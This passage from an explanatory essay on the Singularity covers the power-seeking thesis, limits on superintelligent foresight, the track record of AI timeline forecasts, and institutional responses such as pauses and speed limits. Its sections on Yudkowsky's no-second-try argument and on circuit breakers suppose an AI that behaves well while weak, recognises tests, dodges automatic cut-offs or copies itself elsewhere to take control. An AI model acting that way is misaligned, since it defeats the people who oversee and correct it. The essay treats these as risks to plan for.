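2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to seek power.
3. They are likely to seek so much of it that humanity would permanently lose control if they succeeded.

He points out that an agent usually cares about more than one thing. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the law. So to predict that a machine would take over the world, people need to know how much it cares about what a takeover would damage, as well as how useful the power would be.

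Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory to reach a middle position. He finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that the idea helps much with prediction, because people often cannot tell which of an agent's options would give it more power unless they know what it wants. For example, if an agent can take over either a laboratory or a newspaper, the laboratory would be more useful for curing a disease and the newspaper for changing a law. This is less of a problem when one option offers nearly everything, so Tarsney finds the idea more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

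A superintelligence might fall under that exception. Thorstad's objection still applies, since an agent that could take absolute power might not want to. The thesis is good reason to expect that a machine with long-term goals would, other things being equal, prefer to stay switched on and have more resources, but it isn't enough to predict how far the machine would go to achieve this.

### What no mind could foresee

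People also know some things that a superintelligence could not do. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a machine on Earth could not respond to an event on Mars in less than about six minutes, however fast it thought. Some calculations would also take too long. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every possible 128-bit encryption key would take about 11 trillion years. That limit applies only to trying every key, though, and a smarter mind might instead find a flaw in the encryption.

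Yudkowsky describes a view that, on most interesting problems, each further step in performance takes exponentially more computing power. If so, millions of machines as brilliant as von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one such machine. Yudkowsky doubts this because human evolution did not take ten times as long to go from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it did to go from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

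Chaotic systems set a firmer limit, because small errors in measuring them grow very quickly. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks, where any uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown about 244 million times and is as large as the disks. Nobody can measure the ball's position more accurately than that, so no mind, however intelligent, could predict its path beyond that point.

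But chaos limits a mind's ability to predict events more than its ability to influence them. A good pinball player doesn't need to predict the ball's whole path because, as another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out, the player can use the flippers to keep it from falling straight down the hole. A superintelligence might likewise fail to forecast a chaotic system far ahead but still steer it with frequent small corrections.

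Sotala gives an example of historical chance from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody could have said how. Even so, forecasts could improve, because human experts tend to imagine how events will unfold using only about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology, so a subject that looks unpredictable may only need a better theory.

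*Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes Popper's claim that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results. A superintelligence therefore could not know its own later discoveries in advance. Like Deep Blue's programmers, it also could not know exactly what a smarter successor it designed would do. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an agent has to approve such a successor without that knowledge.

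The limits of pure thought help people predict what a smarter machine will do. If it cannot answer a scientific question by reasoning alone, it will need measurements and experiments, which require laboratories, instruments and energy. People might notice that it is building a laboratory even if they do not know what the experiments are for.

### The statements that survive

How much people can say about a superintelligence depends on the kind of statement.

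| Kind of statement | Example | How well people can make it |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | It will not answer a message from Mars before the message arrives | As firmly as they know the physics |
| Results, given a known goal and a large advantage | It will beat any human at chess | With confidence |
| Intermediate aims | It will prefer not to lose its computers | With moderate confidence, but not how far it will go to keep them |
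| Side effects | Curing a disease will leave people's freedom intact | Poorly, unless they know what else it cares about |
| Exact choices | It will build its next computer from a certain material | Rarely, except in very simple cases |
| New knowledge | It will find a particular new law of physics | Hardly at all |
| Daily life in the world it creates | People will spend their time in a certain way | Mostly guesswork |

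Vinge made predictions of more than one of these kinds. He had little doubt that his fast-thinking prisoner would eventually escape, though he did not say how. That forecast is fairly safe because the prisoner's goal is known and its advantage is enormous. He also imagined a later world in which superhuman minds kept human-level ones as components, some of which only processed signals. That could happen too, but it depends on what the superhuman minds would want and invent, and he could not know either.

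## How well people have forecast AI so far

Good and Vinge both predicted when superhuman machines would arrive. People can check those predictions, and the many AI forecasts made since, whether or not anyone could foresee what such machines would do.

### Good's and Vinge's dates

In 1965 Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The century ended 26 years ago, and no machine yet meets his definition, which requires surpassing people at every intellectual activity. If Good meant only slightly better than even odds, one miss is weak evidence that he forecast badly, because almost half of such forecasts should fail.

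Vinge was more careful in 1993. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making this kind of claim for thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, that forecast has four years left to run. He based it on the steady growth of computing power. He also thought that linking people closely with computers was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than pure AI. That looks wrong so far, though he may still be right about the date.

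Many forecasts of human-level AI used to put it about twenty years away, whenever they were made, which suggests that forecasters were not responding much to evidence. In a 2012 study of 95 dated predictions going back to the 1950s, the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found that more than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, and that experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. The middle of Vinge's range was also about 24 years away when he chose it.

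### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying on the few people who volunteer a prediction. The table gives the year by which the median researcher saw a 50% chance of human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked about machines that could do most jobs as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used a stricter standard, asking about unaided machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. It surveyed 2,778 researchers and repeated questions from 2016 and 2022.

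| Survey | Date for a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012 to 2013 | 2040 to 2050 | 27 to 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The median date researchers gave for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people moved by one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then by 13 years between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT came out. The answer also depends heavily on how the question is worded. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the median answer was 2116, which was 69 years later. Since a machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, researchers probably do not have a firm date in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that the people who answer such surveys may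 be unusually optimistic about their field.

A survey's forecast also depends on how the answers are combined. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each researcher gives only three pairs of years and probabilities. An analyst has to fit a curve to each researcher's answers and then combine the curves, and both steps require judgement. Suppose half of a group is certain that a milestone will be reached in 2040 and the other half is certain of 2100. Averaging their dates gives 2070, but averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2040.

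### Experts, skilled forecasters and outcomes

Forecasts for the next year or two can be scored long before a forecast for 2047. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with 169 people, including experts on subjects such as AI and climate change and "superforecasters", people with proven records of accurate prediction. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025. The experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology and underestimated progress in AI.

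The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters underestimated AI the most. Language models did much better than expected on tests of competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts. Skilled forecasters often start from how slowly things usually change, which works well for most political questions and probably hurt them here. Naam cites the institute's latest accuracy update for his remark that forecasters keep underestimating AI.

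The Forecasting Research Institute now runs regular surveys, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes. One asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026, when the figure stood at 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median answers as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached three hours in April. This time the superforecasters did not expect slower progress than the experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030.

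Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had greatly underestimated the pace of AI progress, and AI experts had somewhat underestimated it. Only the heads of AI companies had overestimated it, by a little. When a company head promised something in six months, a good forecast would have been six to 18 months.

A different choice of forecasts gives nearly the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. By September 2026 five had come due and four had failed, all because they predicted events too soon. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would replace radiologists and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions tend to be bold, so a list of them will contain more forecasts that are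 too early, while the median of a large panel doesn't show its boldest forecasts and will more often be too late.

The largest test of one-year forecasts had 421 participants, who predicted at the start of 2025 where AI would stand at the end of it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives these results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
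| Machine-learning research problems (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2%, soon 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55%, soon 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Hacking competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
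| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on most of the benchmarks, but they underestimated revenue by almost half and overestimated public concern threefold. Most were fairly junior. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, and they were about as accurate as those who expected this later, so accurately predicting next year's benchmarks is little reason to trust someone's date for superintelligence.

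### Scoring AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a much longer forecast, and it is too early to check its most important part. It appeared in April 2025 and describes events month by month, with AI progressing from automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the forecaster Eli Lifland.

The AI 2027 team never presented its scenario as its central forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, one member wrote that 2027 was Kokotajlo's single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but that his median had already moved to 2028 and others on the team had later medians. The essay suggested treating the scenario as an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning the team expected slower progress about four times out of five. So the team's forecast may still be sound if events run somewhat behind the scenario.

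The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published in February, estimated that events were moving at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, based on the predictions that could be measured. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the rise may be because the update dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, one of which had been far behind schedule.

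| Subject | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-Bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Revenue rate of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
| Lead of the top US company over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months in early 2026 |
| China merges its AI projects, mid-2026 | Yes | No sign of it |
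| Public concern about AI | Rises | Flat in the survey the authors chose |

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the forecast of public concern its authors' biggest error, though they suspect that the survey measured concern poorly. It also notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have not reached the level of security that the leading company had in the scenario.

How much AI speeds up AI research matters most to the scenario, and in August the score for it was well behind the others. But in November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put the world five months ahead of the scenario. Much of the change must come from better measurement, since the August score had to rely on surveys, small studies and private estimates. Still, less than three months earlier, even the most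 aggressive version of the team's own model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Other reviewers interpret the same events differently. By April 2026 an online scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, rated 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead or on track, four as behind and 22 as undecided. Naam argues that real AI research is much harder than the benchmarks and so looks nothing like the scenario. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts the acceleration at Anthropic but thinks people have changed their forecasts too quickly. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, and AI that excels at research might still lack the data to master other fields. A larger supply of chips for experiments may also explain much of the acceleration.

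Tadepalli's first point seems right, and it limits what any score for *AI 2027* can show at present. The predictions whose dates have passed cover progress toward automated research. People disagree most about the step from there to superintelligence, which the scenario places in 2027.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner comparison, because people forecast both a benchmark and a particular achievement, and AI now appears to have reached both.

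In December 2024 more than a thousand AI researchers predicted when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids, though formal validation could take several years. If the solution holds, it came 21 months after the predictions, instead of the almost thirty years the researchers had expected. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

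The warning signs in between did not change many minds. In July 2025 a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Over the next two months, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the Millennium question to 277 experts, this time counting substantial help from AI with a solution as enough. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that even with this lower bar, the most doubtful quarter of experts gave a chance of 30% or less by 2040, while the most confident quarter gave 81% or more.

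Todd, a member of the panel, put the chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had expected a wider gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who predicted it. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

The 2054 forecast is a little better than it looks because it was a median, which leaves room for an earlier success. If the chance is the same every year and adds up to 50% by 2054, the chance of success in the first 21 months is about 4%. Events with a 4% or 7% chance do sometimes happen. But this was a leading example of what AI could not yet do, and most forecasters thought it was decades away.

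Forecasters had mixed success predicting scores on FrontierMath, the benchmark of very hard problems with checkable answers. The 421 forecasters predicted 40% for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. In August 2025 Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, and 97% for 2030. The actual score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Hardly anyone in either kind of survey gave a good date for the Millennium problem.

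### Why dates are harder than trends

To forecast a benchmark score a year ahead, people mainly need to know how fast it has been rising and whether that pace will continue. Forecasting the date of an achievement also requires knowing what score corresponds to it, and nobody knew what FrontierMath score would correspond to solving a Millennium problem.

Kokotajlo's forecasts for the automation of coding show how much this can matter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that he changed two estimates in early 2026. He now thought that METR's time horizon was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5, and that AI could take over from a company's software engineers once it managed one-year tasks, instead of three-year tasks, with 80% success. Assuming steady doubling from 1.5 hours and 2,000 working hours in a year, AI would reach the target in about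 five and a half years under the old estimates and about three and a half under the new ones, a shift of two years even though the trend had changed only modestly. Kokotajlo's own model lets growth speed up, so it gives earlier dates, and his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

Trends are easy to extrapolate only while their pace holds. Todd says his early forecasts were too slow largely because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and, unsure whether this would last, he often chose a figure halfway between the old pace and the new one. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2% to 4% can take as much progress as later going from 10% to 20%, so a score that is barely moving may soon climb quickly.

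Greenblatt has been wrong in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he recalled some reasonably strong arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have raised the 50% time horizon to eight hours by August. Progress turned out to be only about 50% faster than its historical rate, with no very large jumps. He then forecast too little progress for 2026.

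Social effects are hard to forecast for other reasons. They depend on what customers, voters and governments decide, and Epoch AI points out that forecasters have less good data to extrapolate from. People have erred in both directions, underestimating how much companies would earn from AI and overestimating how much the public would worry about it. Most correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic output or employment.

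An older tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus fits this only in part. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* found no overall bias across the questions. But forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated the growth of computing power and the number of publications, although all of these are fairly smooth trends.

### Unpredictable, or only uncertain

Some forecasts have predicted AI progress too late and others too early, so people can't correct for the errors by shifting every date in the same direction. Someone might take these errors as proof that nobody can predict the Singularity.

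Past AI forecasts mainly support using wider error bars. Most of the forecasts that failed worst were single dates or narrow ranges. Vinge's 25-year range is still open 33 years after he gave it, while Good's deadline passed long ago. Nearly all the surprises were developments that people had already named but that arrived earlier or later than expected. For example, AI researchers were probably decades off on the Millennium problem, but they had already been asked to forecast it.

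Researchers can score only the questions that somebody asked, so a development that nobody had imagined would not appear in any of these studies. The scores therefore cannot measure how often such surprises happen, and these are the surprises that would best support Vinge's view.

The forecasts in these studies also cover a period when people still directed most AI research. Vinge's argument was about what happens once minds smarter than ours are in charge, so the accuracy of these forecasts doesn't test it. The wrong forecasts have ordinary causes, such as a change in the pace of progress or a poor guess about how hard a problem was, and people made similar mistakes about technology long before AI.

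Error bars can also be too wide to be of much practical use. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues each gave a range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, for when AI could replace a leading company's software engineers if nobody slowed progress.

| Forecaster | Early end | Median | Late end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
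| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three use the same model and have read mostly the same evidence. Their early dates are within five months of each other, but their late dates are up to forty years apart, mostly because Lifland and Halstead give more weight to the possibility of obstacles that nobody has thought of.

By November all three thought AI would probably be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, a harder test than replacing its engineers. So Lifland had brought his median forward by more than two years in under three months. He and his colleagues drew on many kinds of evidence, but METR's report about one company influenced them most.

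## What happens to foresight and gradual adaptation

When forecasters disagree by decades about a date, the natural fallback is to deal with problems as they come. Societies have handled most technologies this way. People start using something new, some get hurt, others work out why, and designers or lawmakers make changes. This requires little foresight, but it takes time and works only if people survive the early mistakes.

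Cars show how long gradual adaptation can take. In 1899 Henry Bliss became the first person in the United States known to have died after being hit by a car. By the mid-1950s, researchers at Cornell University had shown that many people died in crashes because they were thrown out of the car or against hard parts of its interior. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959, Congress passed a vehicle safety law in 1966, and federal rules required belts in new cars from 1968. Few people wore them, so in 1984, 85 years after Bliss died, New York became the first state to require their use. Deaths per mile driven have fallen by more than 90% since the early 1920s.

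People in aviation learn faster because investigators study every serious crash and regulators can ground a whole model. One Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019. American regulators grounded the model three days after the second crash and approved a corrected version 20 months later.

### How long institutions take to respond

The table compares some past response times with takeoffs of three lengths.

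| Response | How long it has taken | Takeoff of 100 hours | Takeoff of six months | Takeoff of five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic safeguard | Seconds, in the flash crash of 2010 | Usable if somebody has already built it | Usable | Usable |
| Emergency order | About 40 minutes on 11 September 2001, from the second plane's impact to the order for all aircraft to land; four and a half months from the first 737 MAX crash to the US grounding | Usable only if officials recognise the danger and act within hours | Usable | Usable |
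| Statute | One day for the US emergency banking law of March 1933; over three years for the EU's AI Act | Too slow in practice | Usable only as emergency legislation | Usable |
| Treaty | 28 months from the report of the ozone hole to the signing of the Montreal Protocol; 21 years for the Law of the Sea | Too slow | Too slow unless countries have nearly agreed already | Usable for a few urgent matters |
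| Redesign after harm | 20 months for the 737 MAX; decades for cars | Too slow | Too slow | Up to three rounds at aviation's pace |

The fast cases depended on earlier work. Congress could pass the banking law in a day because officials had already drafted it and everyone could see that the banks were shut. But officials do not always act quickly when they know about a danger. Within about ten days of the first 737 MAX crash, American regulators warned airlines that one faulty sensor could cause the plane's nose to pitch down repeatedly. They still let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a fix, even after their own analysis in December 2018 projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the problem were not fixed. In a takeoff of 100 hours, officials might spend most of the time finding out what was happening and would have little time left to hesitate.

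In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to greet another tree. The comparison fits treaties better than emergency orders, which can be very quick once someone decides to issue them.

### The argument that there is no second try

Engineers can usually afford to get something wrong the first time. Yudkowsky has long argued that this will not be true of superintelligence. His argument, which he set out in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, goes roughly like this:

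1. If an AI is too weak to take control of the world, people can survive its failures, study them and try again.
2. If an AI is strong enough to take control, one bad failure might leave nobody able to correct it.
3. People can safely test their methods only on the weaker AI.
4. Some faults may appear only in the stronger AI. For example, a weak machine with bad goals has a good reason to behave well until it is strong.
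5. So the methods have to work the first time people rely on them to control an AI that could take over.

None of these steps depends on speed, and even a takeoff lasting thirty years would include a first system able to take control. Speed still matters because it affects how closely that system resembles the last one people had time to study. In a hard takeoff, the one they studied might be many generations older.

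The main objection is that weaker systems provide opportunities for trial and error. If each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, a fault such as deceiving testers should first appear in a system that does it badly. This resembles Christiano's argument that slightly worse versions of any technology come first.

The objection depends on small steps and on having time to learn from each one. Suppose capability doubles every four months and a company releases a model every two months. Each model is then 1.4 times as capable as the last, and people have two months to study it. If progress becomes ten times as fast, capability doubles every 12 days. If the company still releases a model every two months, each is 32 times as capable as the last. The company could keep the steps small by releasing a model every six days, but people would have only six days to learn from each.

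At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, about twice the earlier rate, people can still make useful tries with weaker systems, but they couldn't in a takeoff that lasted hours. A slow pace also doesn't fully answer the fourth step, because a machine that behaves well only while it is weak may give testers nothing to find. Testers can stage situations in which the machine seems able to take control, but a capable machine might recognise the test.

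### A century of progress in a decade

Adaptation could also fail in a takeoff far slower than 100 hours. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider what would happen if AI brought a century of technological progress in a decade. They think this is more likely than not once AI can match human researchers, unless people agree to slow down.

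In their model, research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, which they raise to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. Their conservative scenario has AI research effort growing ten million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. That leaves a wide margin, but nobody has seen how research responds to growth on that scale. They also point out that fields such as mathematics and computer science could advance quickly while drug trials lagged.

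"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" illustrates the effect of faster change by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into ten years. In this scenario, the first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a far riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

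If a century of technological change happened in a decade, people would not speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the century at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. A law that took as long as the EU's AI Act would come into force after about 33 years' worth of technological change at the usual pace.

They accept that people could leave many problems to superintelligent AI if it reliably did what they wanted. For example, they see limited value in spending more now on searching for drugs by hand if AI will soon do it much better. But some work cannot wait:

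- Some dangers may arrive before AI can help with them. A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize power, and would then control the better AI that came later.
- Treaties, new institutions and people's training take years, and superintelligence might not shorten them much.
- Early rules can set lasting precedents. The last major agreement on outer space stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
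- Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country may prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once it has won, it has no reason to share.

A winner strong enough to ignore everyone else could also break the promise that the bargaining argument relies on. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very hard, but they hope AI could help.

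They also suggest starting the intelligence explosion earlier, while there are fewer chips and less room for rapid improvement in software. This could slow the fastest stage, but it would also leave less time to prepare. It therefore makes sense only if slowing that stage is worth more than the lost years, which is hard to know in advance.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think gradual adaptation will keep working. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI may transform society as electricity did, but over decades. After a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, people have to learn to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes can kill people.

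American factories, for example, adapted to electricity gradually. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900. Owners gained most once they had rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which took decades.

Early evidence suggests that AI adoption has been gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it helped with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. At the end of 2025, AI still had no large effect on economic output or employment. But AI companies' revenue grew much faster than forecasters expected, so adoption has not been slow by every measure.

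In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence, and they see a widening gap between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. They want institutions to reform and call society's ability to withstand and recover from harm the most neglected defence.

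This argument is strong for hospitals, courts and factories, where a better model changes little until people reorganise their work. It applies less well to AI companies, which can use their own models without waiting for outside buyers to adopt them. Claude was already leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development by August 2026. The argument also applies little to a machine acting through computer networks. An attacker does not have to wait for its victims to adopt AI, because people have already connected their banks, offices and power stations to those networks.

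Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that capability is not the same as power. People decide what an AI system can access, and they can restrict it, monitor it and use other AI systems for defence. These controls would work against a hard takeoff only if they held when companies were in a hurry and the machines were very capable, and data on how quickly offices adopt AI cannot show whether they would.

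### Preparing for what nobody can foresee

Even if people cannot foresee the Singularity, they may still be able to prepare for it. A fire brigade does not know which house will burn next or what will start the fire, but it knows that it will need water, trained people and a clear road. Similarly, a government that does not know what a superintelligence would do could still train staff, make sure essential services can run without the internet and decide who has the authority to shut down a data centre.

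Such measures can be worth their cost even if the danger is unlikely. Suppose one costs a million dollars and would reduce a billion-dollar loss by 1%, or ten million dollars. It pays for itself on average if the chance of the loss is above one in ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that much of the preparation would cost little if no intelligence explosion came, and that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. They favour measures that would help in many different futures, because planners in 1925 could not have foreseen much of what the next century brought.

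General preparation helps only if enough people and equipment survive to use it. The fatalist is right that it would therefore be of little use against a machine that could defeat every defence at once.

Vinge hoped people might keep up by enhancing their own minds. In 2005 he saw good arguments that banning research would be futile. He thought enhanced researchers might not slow the transition, but could at least understand and influence more of it. His friend Mike Gannis objected that human minds carry violent instincts from evolution, while machines designed from scratch might be less destructive. Vinge considered this a real danger, and wanted the research to be public and its benefits to reach as many people as possible.

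AI has since advanced much faster than human enhancement, so enhancement is unlikely to be ready in time for a takeoff in the next few years. AI advisers are the closest available substitute. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted in 2025 that British and American civil servants in sensitive jobs could not easily use the best public models, and wanted governments to fix this early. Even with an excellent adviser, an official would still have to read, understand and decide at human speed.

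### Rules that people agree in advance

People can do the slow part of a decision beforehand by agreeing on what will happen when a certain sign appears.

| Measure | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for a pause | Developers stop when an agreed measure passes a set level | They may dispute the measurement or the definition |
| Automatic circuit breaker | Software cuts off a model's computers or network access when it detects a set pattern | A capable model might avoid triggering it, or run copies elsewhere |
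| Reports of generation times | Developers tell a regulator how long each round of improvement takes | The reports give warning but do not slow anything |
| Speed limit | Developers may raise capability only so much a month, or must wait before using a new model for research | A monthly limit needs a reliable measure of capability, and during a wait the old model can carry on the research |

Ord mentions monthly speed limits and enforced pauses at set levels of capability. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a point that marks the start of the intelligence explosion, such as AI automating half of the work of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed point, each advance might seem too small to justify a response.

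Such rules are hard to word. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) explains that some companies count any help from AI in improving models as recursive self-improvement, while others mean only fully autonomous work. A ban based on the broad definition would have taken effect years ago, while one based on the narrow definition might take effect too late. Even Anthropic's carefully worded threshold left room for dispute after METR found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

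*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for a speed limit. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

A company would lose less time than the full length of the wait, because it could continue its research with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster. In a 60-day wait, the company would still do the work that would have taken 50 days with the new model, so it would lose only ten days.

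*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to two milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
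|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

These estimates are very uncertain and not independent. Lifland also assumed, generously, that the 60-to-90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Even so, none of the delays comes close to the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Four months would be enough for an emergency order and perhaps an emergency law, but probably not for a treaty.

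A waiting period could make a much bigger difference to a hard takeoff. If reaching superintelligence required several new models, each helping to build the next, a 60-day wait between models would make it impossible to get there in 100 hours. In Ord's terms, the rule would set a minimum generation time. It would not stop a company that ignored it, a single model that improved enormously in one round, or a series of updates that each seemed too small to count as a new model.

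### The cost of a false alarm

Pausing has drawbacks even when it is the right decision. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine, a needless pause could leave other families in the same position. A company that pauses alone may also lose its lead to a less careful rival. A long pause could also create a hardware overhang, since manufacturers would probably keep making chips.

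In 1976, American health officials feared a deadly influenza epidemic and vaccinated about 45 million people in under three months. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused roughly one extra case of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an illness that can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. The officials' fear was reasonable, but the programme also damaged trust in later warnings.

False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose that one in 20 sharp accelerations in AI progress is the start of a runaway, and that a warning system detects 90% of these but also goes off for 10% of the harmless ones. Only about a third of its alarms would be real. Pausing at every alarm would still be worthwhile if a runaway did more than about three times as much damage as a pause, provided that the pause reliably prevented it. Anyone who thinks a runaway could end in human extinction would put the damage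 far above that threshold. The threshold is much higher for someone who doubts that a pause would work or expects rivals to carry on.

Short pauses with a fixed end date can limit these drawbacks. A two-week pause does little harm if the alarm is false, and it gives researchers time to check. But two weeks may be too short to learn much, and the company would then have to decide again whether to pause with hardly any more evidence.

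### Commitments so far

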